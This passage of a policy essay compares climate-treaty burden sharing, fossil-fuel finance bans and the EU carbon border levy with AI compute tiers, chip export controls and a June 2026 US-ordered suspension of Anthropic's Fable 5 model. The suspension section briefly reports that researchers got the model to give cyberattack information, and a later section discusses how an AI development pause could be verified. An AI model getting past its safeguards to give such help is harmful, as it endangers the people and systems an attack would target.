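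Nvidia called the framework misguided and warned that buyers would turn to other suppliers. The European Commission objected because the framework put 17 EU members in the middle tier and so divided the single market. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". That same week, Reuters reported a preliminary deal under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

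Like Annex I, the framework sorted countries largely by their political ties. But Annex I gave the heaviest duties to rich countries, while the framework left the United States and its closest allies almost free and restricted everyone else. No other government could vote on the framework or refuse the tier it was given. This gives poorer countries that remember the climate talks good reason to distrust AI tiers drawn up by the leading powers, even when the stated purpose is safety.

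### Decades and months

Annex I became outdated slowly. China overtook the United States in yearly emissions in about 2006, 14 years after governments wrote the list, and diplomats could foresee this. The Byrd-Hagel resolution predicted in 1997 that developing countries' emissions would exceed the OECD's by about 2015.

Country groupings for AI can become outdated with less warning than the climate lists. One week after the Biden administration published its tiers, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones of the time. Turkey's dispute over the climate lists took nine years. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third of its level each year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold in that time. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by an expert group under the China-based World Internet Conference, contrasts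 multilateral talks that last years with AI systems that change monthly or even weekly.

Nigeria has too few chips to become a frontier power within months of signing a treaty. The first countries a list would misclassify are those that already have a moderate amount of compute, such as India and the United Arab Emirates.

### Four rules for moving between groups

An AI treaty could sort countries by a rule that moves them between groups automatically, rather than by a fixed list. The simplest criteria are income, installed compute, the largest training run so far, and a country's own declaration. The table shows where each criterion would probably place four countries if the treaty had one group with heavier duties and one with lighter duties.

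| Rule | China | India | United Arab Emirates | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | Lighter, but near the line | Lighter | Heavier | Lighter |
| Compute installed | Heavier | Probably heavier | Heavier | Lighter |
| Largest training run | Heavier | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | Lighter |
| Self-declaration | Probably lighter | Probably lighter | Probably lighter | Lighter |

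Income is easy to measure and hard to fake, but it shows what a country can pay better than what AI it can build. China, the only frontier power of the four, would have lighter duties than the United Arab Emirates, at least until its income crossed the threshold, which a change in the exchange rate could cause. India and Nigeria would be in the same group, although India is far more likely to train a dangerous model.

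Installed compute is more closely tied to the danger, but outsiders measure it badly. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, count 296 data centres in India, 57 in the United Arab Emirates and 28 in Nigeria. India has about five times as many as the United Arab Emirates but may not have more compute, because one huge data centre full of AI chips can do more computing than a hundred ordinary ones that host websites. Even the count is uncertain. The report gives the United States over 5,400 data centres on one page and about 4,400 on another, from different sources.

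Counting chips would be better, but the chips in a country may not belong to it. American companies will own or rent many of those in the Gulf, and Chinese engineers have trained models on rented servers in Malaysia. A rule based on compute would move the host country into the group with heavier duties, while the company's home country stayed in its old group. Still, the host has a responsibility. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries such as India and Singapore could become important to AI safety because foreigners might train advanced systems in their data centres. They note that India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of them among the world's 500 fastest.

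A rule that sorts countries by their largest training run measures the activity that worries people, but only after it has happened. India could have enough chips and researchers to train a dangerous model and keep its lighter duties until somebody trained one, which might be too late. A country's group also depends heavily on the threshold. Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train in 2023. That is almost four times the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty but far below what frontier models use today. A developer could also hide a run or split it among several countries.

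Self-declaration, the Paris Agreement's method, would bring in the most members. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* says this method widened participation in climate policy, but that it also lets countries choose weak targets, and that countries with poor records hesitate to criticise others. A country strong in AI could choose the group with lighter obligations and keep building.

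Declarations can still be useful, because a country may accept heavier duties without giving up a label it values. China did something like this at the World Trade Organization, where members declare for themselves whether they are developing countries. In September 2025 it promised not to seek new special treatment in trade talks, but insisted that it was still a developing country. An AI agreement could allow such offers, as the climate convention did with Kazakhstan, but it could not safely rely on them.

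### Combining the measures

Cai and Guan try to capture these differences by combining many indicators. They assess a country's infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulation, and place it in one of three bands: low, medium or medium-high. They leave out a "high" band because they think no southern country comes close to the United States or China across the board. They then consider what each government wants from AI, which gives four types:

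- development-first countries, such as Nigeria and Kenya, which want AI mainly for farming, health and public services
- rule-balancing countries, such as Indonesia and Malaysia, which adapt outside rules through regional cooperation
- sovereignty-shaping countries, such as India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, which have enough money, market size or influence to promote rules of their own
- external-embedding countries, such as Fiji, which mostly adopt rules written elsewhere

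The differences they find are large. Everyone in the United Arab Emirates is online, compared with about 65% of Indians and 41% of Nigerians. In a ranking of how ready governments are to use AI, the Emirates come 19th, India 27th and Nigeria 70th. Any agreement that gave all three the same duties because they belong to the "Global South" would repeat the mistake of 1992.

China does not appear in the table of countries. Cai and Guan treat it as one of the powers that make the rules, alongside the United States and the European Union, although it still presents itself as a developing country at the UN. If Cai and Guan are right, China would have a weak claim to lighter AI duties.

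The typology would not work as a way to assign duties, and it is not offered as one. It groups countries by their policy position at a given moment, not by a permanent identity. Mexico, for instance, is in the sovereignty-shaping group although it ranks 77th for readiness, below Nigeria and Kenya. Grouping countries by policy makes sense in a study of how governments behave, but in a treaty it would let a government change its obligations by rewriting its AI strategy. A rule based on readiness could penalise governments for hiring competent regulators, because readiness measures how well a state can use and regulate AI.

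The World Internet Conference's November 2025 report comes closer to a rule. It cites CBDR and proposes sharing duties according to each country's level of development, technological capacity and ability to govern. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models, and the people and countries affected would have a right to supervise them. The report also cites a UN finding that 118 of the 193 member states had taken part in none of seven recent AI governance initiatives.

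The proposal has no thresholds, and its three criteria can conflict. For example, a country with many chips and weak regulators would owe more because of its technology but less because of its government. This may be the most dangerous combination, since the regulators could do little to stop a careless company. The sensible response would be to help such a country strengthen its inspectorate quickly while still applying the full limits on training.

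### A separate test for each duty

The climate lists separate some duties from others, which is better than ranking countries on a single scale. When Turkey left Annex II and stayed on Annex I, it no longer had to pay for others but still had to limit its own emissions. Drafters of an AI agreement could likewise set a separate test for each duty. Whether a country contributes money could depend on its income. Whether inspectors visit a data centre could depend on its size, whoever owns it and wherever it is. The ceiling on training would apply to every project before it started, whether or not a country had already done anything dangerous.

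Under these tests, the United Arab Emirates would pay into a common fund and open its largest sites to inspectors. India would receive some help with its costs, but its biggest data centres would face the same inspections. Nigeria would receive more help and have very little to inspect. China would contribute something, though less per person than the Emirates, and its companies would submit their plans for large models, as American companies would. None of the four would have to accept or reject the label "developing".

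Regular reviews could keep the income test up to date. The UN already does this for its list of least developed countries, which a country normally leaves only after meeting the criteria at two reviews in a row, three years apart. That is quick enough for deciding who pays, but the compute needed for a given model might fall 27-fold between the two reviews, so the tests for inspections and training would have to take effect automatically.

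Under Annex I, nobody could give southern governments new duties without their consent, which was the feature they valued most. Automatic tests would remove that protection, though a vote on any change to the thresholds would restore some of it.

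## African objections to the end of fossil-fuel finance and limits on access to computing power

Rich countries can limit what poorer ones build by refusing to lend or sell to them. This requires neither a treaty nor the poorer country's consent, so the protection southern governments valued in Annex I cannot prevent it. Several African leaders say rich countries did this when they stopped financing gas projects abroad. In June 2026 an American order briefly restricted users of AI in a similar way.

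### What lenders stopped financing

The World Bank acted first, announcing in 2017 that it would stop funding upstream oil and gas (exploration and extraction) from 2019, according to Reuters (2025). It would still consider gas projects in the poorest countries. Inside Climate News' *Wealthy Nations Continue to Finance Natural Gas for Developing Countries* reports that public lenders provided an average of $15.9 billion a year for gas in low- and middle-income countries between 2017 and 2019, four times as much as for wind or solar.

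A larger group of lenders followed at COP26, the climate talks in Glasgow in November 2021. They promised to stop giving new public money directly to fossil-fuel projects abroad by the end of 2022, according to Devex. The promise exempted projects that capture their carbon dioxide and allowed other limited exceptions compatible with keeping warming to 1.5°C. UNFCCC's *End of Coal in Sight at COP26* counted 25 countries, plus public finance institutions, and estimated that they could shift $17.8 billion a year to clean energy.

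The pledge, now called the Clean Energy Transition Partnership, covers export finance, development finance and aid. It does not stop private banks from lending or governments from spending their own money, and it does not close any existing power stations.

Most lenders have sharply cut fossil-fuel finance. Oil Change International's *International alliance drives a 78% drop in international fossil fuel finance* (2025) puts the fall by 2024 at up to 78% from the 2019–2021 level, or $11.3 billion to $16.3 billion a year. Norway and Australia kept the promise, while Oil Change International names Germany as the main violator. The United States left the alliance in February 2025. eNCA's *World Bank lifts ban on nuclear energy financing* reports that it also urged the World Bank to rethink its limits on gas. In June 2025 the bank's board ended its ban on nuclear power but could not agree on upstream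 gas.

### How much carbon is at stake

Yemi Osinbajo, then Nigeria's vice president, objected to ending fossil-fuel finance in a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Divestment Delusion*, which BusinessDay reprinted. He wrote that the roughly one billion people in sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa had produced less than 1% of all carbon emissions to date. The region's power stations had a combined capacity of 81 gigawatts, compared with 108 in the United Kingdom. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, writing in The Independent (Uganda) in 2022, put the whole continent's share of yearly emissions at about 3%. South Africa's coal and North Africa's industries explain most of the difference between the two percentages.

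Osinbajo also cited an estimate by Todd Moss, founder of the Energy for Growth Hub. If the same billion people tripled their electricity use overnight and generated all the extra power from gas, world emissions would rise by about 0.6%. That is roughly 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about a third of what Germany emits.

The estimate leaves out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines, and the gas that African countries sell abroad. Osinbajo himself says gas plants last 25 to 30 years. Thirty years of those extra emissions would use up about 4% of the 150 billion tonnes left in the budget for 1.5°C, but less than 1% of the budget for 2°C.

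Africa's share may not stay small either. Museveni (2021), in *Letting us use reliable energy doesn’t mean a climate disaster*, predicted that Africans would use more energy than the European Union by around 2050. The economist Vijaya Ramachandran avoids this problem by making a more limited claim. Ramachandran and Baker (2022), in *Let Them Eat Carbon*, found that emissions from the world's 64 poorest countries would remain very low for decades, even if their economies grew rapidly and they did nothing to cut emissions. The argument from small emissions therefore holds for much longer for a very poor country like Malawi than for Egypt.

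### Reliable power, fertiliser and exports

Gas can do some things that solar panels do badly. Operators can quickly turn up a gas plant when clouds arrive or people come home in the evening. Manufacturers make most nitrogen fertiliser from gas, by extracting hydrogen from methane and combining it with nitrogen from the air. Museveni warned that farming would suffer without this fertiliser and that manufacturers would not invest where power was unreliable. Osinbajo added that, for cooking, bottled gas was replacing charcoal and kerosene, whose smoke kills people indoors.

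Ramachandran argued in *Nature* that lenders' blanket bans on fossil-fuel funding would entrench poverty. In Axios' *Poor countries push for lenience in banning fossil-fuel financing* (2021), Ramachandran said lenders should invest in technologies that would let countries replace fossil fuels, and warned that cutting off money first would devastate the poorest. Public loans matter more than their size suggests because they reassure private investors. Osinbajo gave the example of Azura-Edo, a gas plant that international lenders helped to build and that raised Nigeria's generating capacity by 10%.

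Some African environmental campaigners disagreed. Oilwatch's *A Response to “The Divestment Delusion”* welcomed the withdrawal of money as long-overdue action by the main polluters, even where it affected countries short of energy. Gas finance may not bring power to Africans, because much of the gas leaves the continent. Nigeria has exported liquefied gas since 1999, yet more than 80 million Nigerians still have no electricity. Most of the gas from the large fields off northern Mozambique is also for export. Bouwer and colleagues point out that extraction does not always benefit the country that owns the gas, especially where multinational companies take much of the revenue.

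Gas projects can also lose their value before a country has finished paying for them. Nigeria must pay for Azura-Edo's capacity whether or not its grid can carry the power, and the grid rarely carries more than about 5 of the country's 13 gigawatts. Ghana's finance minister said in 2019 that the country was spending over half a billion dollars a year on power capacity it did not need. An export terminal would face a similar problem if European buyers cut their use of gas as they have promised.

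Solar power has become cheaper since these leaders wrote. Osinbajo said Nigerians could not be forced to wait for battery prices to fall, but those prices have since fallen a long way, and large solar sites with batteries can now compete with gas in sunny places. Fertiliser made without gas still costs more. There is still a good case for some gas plants that support a weak grid and for a few fertiliser factories that can each supply several countries, but it gives little support to export terminals.

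The lenders' main failure was offering too little in place of the finance they withdrew. *Acting on climate and poverty* (Lankes, Soubeyran and Stern, 2022) argues that if governments fail on either climate change or poverty, they will fail on the other. But *International fossil fuel finance slashed under pledge* (Argus Media, 2025) reports that only a fifth of the money withdrawn from fossil fuels went to clean energy abroad, so a government that lost a loan for a gas plant had little reason to expect one for solar panels and a better grid.

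### Gas at home

Countries that refused to finance fossil-fuel projects in Africa continued to burn these fuels themselves. Osinbajo noted that Belgium had doubled its gas use since 1990 and that Germany planned to burn coal until 2038. European and American companies were also developing African gas for export to Europe and Asia while their governments withdrew money from gas projects that would serve Africans. Ramachandran called this colonialism in green, according to *Rich countries’ climate policies are colonialism in green*, an episode of the podcast In Pursuit of Development.

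The African charge of a double standard became much harder to answer after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That April, Italy signed a deal for up to 9 billion cubic metres more Algerian gas a year, and Algeria soon replaced Russia as Italy's largest gas supplier. Germany's chancellor discussed gas with Senegal in May, and Mozambique shipped its first liquefied gas to Europe in November. *Museveni Calls Out Western Nations Looking to Bring Back Coal Power* reports that Museveni called Germany's removal of wind turbines to make way for coal a "reprehensible double standard".

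The lenders' hypocrisy does not show that burning more gas in Africa would be wise. Germany could have answered the charge of hypocrisy by closing its coal plants and ending its gas purchases, even if Ghana built no new plants. But Germany justified its exceptions by saying that people needed energy and alternatives would take time, which was also Osinbajo's argument. A government that accepts this reason for itself cannot easily reject it when it comes from a country where people use far less energy.

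### Who had a say

The complaint that nobody asked Africans is only partly true of the Glasgow statement. Ethiopia, Mali and Zambia signed it, though Nigeria and Uganda did not, and IISD (2023) counts 15 low- and middle-income countries among the partnership's members. But these members lend very little abroad, so signing required them to change almost nothing and gave them little influence over the countries that lend more. The idea came from a British campaign against the country's own export credit agency, according to The Conversation's *How a grassroots UK campaign sparked a multi-billion-dollar exit* (2026).

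Borrowers have votes at the World Bank, but the richest shareholders have more. The Center for Global Development observes that limits on development-bank lending affect only poorer client countries, while the shareholder governments set their own timetables for leaving coal. Those governments can also reverse their policies. The United States joined the Glasgow pledge in 2021, but by 2025 it was pressing for more gas lending. An African energy minister planning a plant that would last 30 years thus faced opposite American policies within four years.

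### How an AI supplier can cut off a country

An AI supplier has more immediate control than a lender. When a bank stops lending, the power stations it has already financed keep running. An AI company can withdraw a service that people are using that day, and it has several ways to restrict access:

- suspending the cloud account through which a customer rents chips
- refusing requests from a particular country or from people of a particular nationality
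- releasing a model to chosen partners first, and to everyone else later or never
- sending some questions to a weaker model

A local data centre would not necessarily protect an African customer from US export controls. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, explains that these controls generally follow the technology and the company, so a US order could apply to an American firm's servers in Nairobi. She compares the risk of a two-tier system to what happened in the 1990s, when American law treated strong encryption as a munition and companies sold weaker versions abroad.

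Governments can apply these controls to software as well as chips. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says companies may have to treat a request sent to a controlled AI model as an export. *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) points out that Washington cannot turn off a small model downloaded to a health worker's phone.

### The suspension of June 2026

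On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide. Its sister model, Mythos 5, had similar capabilities but fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to provide information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, while its other models remained available.

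Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The administration blamed the company, and an official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group that Fortune (2026) puts at over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, as conditions, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models, and the Commerce Department kept the power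 to reimpose controls. At the government's request, OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The practical harm in Africa was probably small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. In *America Switched Off My AI*, khanmjk (2026), a paying customer in South Africa, describes opening a coding tool to test the model and finding it gone. A clinic that had relied on the model for a year would have had a much more serious problem.

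The order also gave customers a reason to look elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals in India for a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and calls to use open-source and Chinese models. Museveni had similarly responded to Western limits on energy finance by praising investment from China, Turkey and India. Withholding something for safety reasons therefore achieves less if another supplier will sell it without the same precautions.

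### The African objections applied to compute

The argument from Africa's small share is even stronger for compute than for carbon. African countries have less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity and about 18% of its people, according to Vota. Tripling that capacity would add less than 2% to the world total, and most of the new capacity would run existing models. Keeping ordinary chips or cloud accounts from African universities would do almost nothing to prevent dangerous training runs.

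A small share is a weaker defence when the danger is misuse. If a model can help someone break into a bank's computers, a criminal in Europe could rent an account in an exempt African country. The exemption would need checks on who was using each account, even if very few people in that country were likely to misuse the model.

The argument from need leads to a different conclusion for AI than for energy. Museveni preferred gas because investors could rely on it, while solar power failed on overcast days. Access to a foreign frontier model can end without warning, so a smaller downloaded model is more reliable. Vota recommends that African countries own the models behind essential services and borrow frontier models for extra capability, on terms that let them leave. Owning a model does not remove every dependence on other countries. Lelapa AI, the South African company behind InkubaLM, rents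 its chips overseas.

Cybersecurity is a better example of a need for frontier models. In April Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model to selected partners, including companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them. African users of American software benefit from those repairs. But a mobile-money company in Kenya that wrote its own code gets no such help, and attackers may have a similar model by the time the company gains access. Giving such companies supervised early access would probably make people safer.

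The arguments against African demands for gas also apply to plans for African data centres. A data centre in Johannesburg may mainly serve foreign customers, as a gas export terminal does. AI chips become outdated within several years, so a government that borrows heavily to buy them could be left with debt and old equipment much sooner than one that borrows to build a gas plant. Running small models on existing phones is cheaper than building data centres, as solar panels are often cheaper than gas plants, but small models cannot do everything a frontier model does.

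The complaint about consent is more serious for the June suspension than for the Glasgow pledge. The lenders gave about a year's notice, published their exceptions and left existing projects alone. The American order came without notice or a date for restoring access, and customers could not appeal. Abdillahi notes that African governments read about it in the news. Anthropic wants the law to set a fair and transparent process for blocking unsafe models, but an American law could protect the company without giving a Kenyan hospital any rights.

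The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), delivered in Geneva a week after the controls ended, called for the Global South to have an equal voice in AI policies and standards. No government could consult every country before acting in an emergency, but it could agree in advance on notice for hospitals, time for them to switch to another model, and a way to appeal. Abdillahi thinks African states should negotiate for access as a bloc now, because building their own capacity could take five to ten years.

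### When a developer uses what it withholds

A developer that keeps a model from others while its own staff use it is the nearest AI equivalent to a lender that refuses to finance gas abroad while its own country burns it. But the developer may have a safety reason for the unequal treatment that the lender lacks. A tonne of carbon emitted in Germany causes as much warming as one emitted in Ghana. If the danger from a model is criminal misuse, though, a few hundred vetted and closely monitored employees are much less dangerous than the general public.

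That defence fails if the danger is that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI. In that case, a developer's own research is the most dangerous use of a model, and a company that withheld a model for this reason while using it to build the next one would be applying the double standard. When Fable 5 first came out, it gave customers deliberately worse answers about how to build powerful AI models. Unless Anthropic's own researchers worked under the same limit, they could get help from its models that was withheld from customers.

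The June order had a similar flaw. It barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using the models but let American employees use them. Nationality was a poor test of who could use the models safely, since it would have barred even a vetted Kenyan engineer working in the company's office.

Even a justified restriction can give a developer an unfair advantage. A developer that withholds a model for security reasons can still use it to write better software or design its next product, while its customers and competitors wait. It could reduce this advantage by letting its staff use the model only for security work until the model is ready for others.

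An equal pause would go further by setting the same limits on what everyone may do with a model. From an agreed date, no company could train a more capable system or use its strongest models, released or not, to develop one. Security testers could keep working under outside supervision, and clinics could keep the models they already had. A laboratory in California would then have to give up the same research as one in Nairobi.

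Such a pause would be hard to verify, because research inside a company can look like ordinary use. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir doubts that Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. Amodei proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees, so they could inspect logs and training plans at each company. Both governments would have to allow this, and a pause that only American companies observed would leave Chinese ones free to continue.

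A pause that applied equally to everyone would answer the charge of hypocrisy, but African users would still have to wait for better models, and AI companies would keep the chips and expertise they already had. The United States and China could also agree to such a pause without consulting any African government.

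## Are carbon border levies and AI chip export controls protectionist?

Trade rules can also limit what poorer countries build. The European Union now charges importers of certain goods for the carbon dioxide that foreign factories emit in making them, and the United States requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to many countries. European and American officials defend these rules as protection against climate change and military threats. Critics in India, China and elsewhere say the rules protect rich countries' industries.

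### How the EU levy works

European factories already pay for their emissions under the EU's emissions trading system, which requires a German steelworks, for example, to hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which applies an equivalent charge to imports. The mechanism covers aluminium, cement, electricity, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026). Silva (2026) reports in *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension* that the European Commission has proposed adding 180 products made from steel and aluminium.

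An importer works out the charge in four steps:

1. Count the emissions from making the goods. The importer can use the factory's own figures, if an accredited verifier has checked them, or a default value for the product and country.
2. Subtract an amount for free allowances. The EU gives its own factories some allowances free, so importers get a matching deduction. Both will shrink to nothing by 2034.
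3. Subtract a credit for any carbon price the producer has paid at home.
4. Buy one certificate for each tonne that remains, at the average auction price of EU allowances.

Importers who bring in less than 50 tonnes of these goods a year are exempt, but the exemption does not cover electricity or hydrogen. Default emissions values include a mark-up, 10% for most goods in 2026, to encourage factories to measure their emissions. The Luxembourg government guide *CBAM certificates and price* (environnement.public.lu) explains that the levy counts emissions from the electricity used to make cement and fertilisers, but not steel and aluminium. An Indian steelworks that switches to solar power therefore does not reduce the levy on its steel.

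Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the EU recognises carbon-pricing systems in China, India, Turkey and several other countries, but credits against its border levy only the carbon costs a producer has actually paid after free allowances and rebates. The foreign charge must also apply to goods sold in the producer's own country. India could therefore keep the revenue by charging its steelmakers for carbon itself, but not by taxing only the steel they export to Europe.

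The EU's carbon border levy has applied to imports since 1 January 2026, but nobody has paid it yet. Certificates go on sale on 1 February 2027, and importers have until 30 September 2027 to surrender them for their 2026 imports, according to Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*.

### The charge on a tonne of steel

Suppose a coal-based steelworks emits 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the EU's benchmark for that steel is 1.3 tonnes. (The Luxembourg guide lists 1.288 for one group of Chinese iron and steel products.) In 2026 the importer may deduct 97.5% of the benchmark, or about 1.27 tonnes, and must buy certificates for the remaining 0.93 tonnes.

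The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* lists a first-quarter price of €75.36 per certificate, and *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro* (Crane, 2026) gives a third-quarter price of €82.32. At the third-quarter price, the importer owes about €77.

| Case | Charge per tonne of steel |
|---|---|
| Verified emissions, 2026 | €77 |
| Default value with the 10% mark-up, 2026 | €95 |
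| Verified emissions, 2026, after the producer paid €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home | €55 |
| Verified emissions, no free allowances, same certificate price | €181 |

If the steel sells for €600 a tonne, the charge adds about 13% in 2026 and 30% once the free allowances end. A German steelworks with the same emissions would face roughly the same cost.

### Estimated losses in Africa and India

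The importer pays the levy, but a foreign producer may have to cut its price to keep the sale. In 2021 the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, modelled a levy of $44 per tonne of carbon dioxide. It estimated that the levy would lower incomes in developing countries by $5.9 billion, raise them in developed countries by $2.5 billion, and reduce world emissions by only 0.1%.

The best-known estimate for Africa is much larger. In 2023 the African Climate Foundation and the London School of Economics put the possible loss at about 1% of the continent's income, or $25 billion a year. But the estimate is based on a carbon price of €87 a tonne and a levy on all imports, so it overstates the cost of the present levy. Losses could still be severe for particular industries. The study estimated that African aluminium exports to the EU could fall by up to 14%, and iron and steel exports by about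 8%.

The Centre for Science and Environment estimated in 2024 that the levy would add a tax of about 25% to the Indian goods it covers, equal to about 0.05% of India's economy. India then had no carbon price to deduct from the levy. A rough calculation for steel alone gives a smaller figure. If India sold the EU 3 million tonnes a year, and making each tonne produced 2.5 tonnes of emissions, the charge at the benchmark and price above would be about €300 million in 2026 and €620 million without free allowances. The larger sum is less than 0.02% of India's economy, though a few steel towns would bear most of it.

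### Equal treatment of goods or of countries

Brazil, South Africa, India and China have jointly opposed carbon border charges since before the European levy became law. They say such charges discriminate against them and breach the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). The levy makes an Indian exporter pay the European carbon price regardless of what target India chose under the Paris Agreement or which countries emitted most in the past.

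The EU replies that the levy prevents leakage, in which production moves to countries that charge less for carbon. In UNCTAD's model, the levy reduced the share of Europe's emissions cuts that leaked abroad from about 13% to 5%, which gives this claim some support. The EU also says it treats a tonne of carbon dioxide the same wherever a factory emits it.

That is a good answer to the charge of favouring European factories, but CBDR is about countries, and a levy can treat goods equally without giving countries the different treatment they agreed on in 1992. The exempt countries are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, which belong to the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it. This is logical if the only aim is equal carbon prices, but it exempts four of the world's richest countries and not Malawi.

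The EU could have exempted the least developed countries from its carbon border levy with little harm to the climate. It already admits almost all their exports except arms duty-free. An exemption for India would be harder to defend, because India has a large steel industry that could expand to serve European buyers.

### What the climate conferences decided

At COP30 in Belém in November 2025, governments repeated the 1992 climate convention's statement that climate measures, "including unilateral ones", should not be a means of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. They also agreed to hold talks on trade and climate each June from 2026 to 2028, with the World Trade Organization (WTO) taking part. The decision did not say whether the EU levy broke the rule.

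*Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (Euronews, 2026) reports that opposition to the levy was still growing before COP31. The conference failed to adopt its main political decision. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), the campaign group Third World Network blames the EU for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. *COP31 climate change conference* (European Parliament, 2026) says instead that a small group of countries blocked such a reference and a larger group would not accept a text without it.

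The levy did not cause the decision to fail. Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries were willing to accept the text even though they thought it did too little about unilateral trade measures. Governments also failed to agree on the work of a forum that considers how climate policies affect other countries. A draft of the failed decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), restated CBDR, but this would not have settled whether the levy complies with that principle.

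### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It said that China was using such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights.

The department has changed the controls often. Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just within the first limits, so in October 2023 the department changed how it measured performance and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries to prevent resale to China. In December 2024 it also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. The Trump administration never enforced the three-tier rule of January 2025.

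The administration then allowed some sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25%.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main changes:

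- A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips.
- Sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the customer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States.
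- Earlier licence requirements return for other groups of countries, including China.
- Most of the three-tier rule is formally gone, including its controls on the weights of AI models.

The threshold for remote access would have applied to the Chinese engineers who rented about 300 servers in Malaysia. At the usual eight chips per server, they had about three times the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The wording also covers companies based in other embargoed countries, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, though few Congolese companies could afford to rent that much compute.

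### Containment or security?

The Chinese government says the United States is using security as a pretext to hold back a competitor. American officials have provided some evidence for this claim. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that in some technologies the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, still includes American technology leadership in its mission. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes.

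Those who defend the chip controls on security grounds reply that nobody can tell civilian from military use by looking at a chip. A data centre that trains a model for hospitals can train one for missile targeting the next month, and American inspectors cannot check which it is doing. Sullivan said in 2023 that the controls were narrow and not a technology blockade. BIS (2026) says the November rule aims to stop customers from avoiding existing controls by renting chips in other countries.

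This reply is plausible for large data centres that serve Chinese companies. It is harder to reconcile with allowing H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, because a payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. Some officials argue that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but that argument concerns market share as well as security.

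Poorer countries can suffer from this rivalry without being its target. A Brazilian company now has to wait for a licence that an American company in the same São Paulo data centre does not need. Most African countries are not on any of the lists, but their companies may rent chips in countries that are.

### Pricing imports and refusing exports

A carbon border levy is a charge on imports, while an export control blocks sales to foreign buyers. An Indian steelmaker can pay the levy, cut its emissions, or sell its steel in Kenya. A company that cannot get a licence for Nvidia's chips cannot buy them at any price, and its alternatives are mostly Chinese chips that are less powerful and scarcer. Because the company needs chips to make other things, going without them can cost it far more than the chips themselves would.

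A government usually has more freedom to withhold its own country's goods than to tax those of other countries. The United States is not expected to sell China fighter jets, for example. But the chip controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can forbid a Taiwanese company to supply a Chinese customer even if the governments of Taiwan and China would both allow the sale.

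### The environmental and security exceptions

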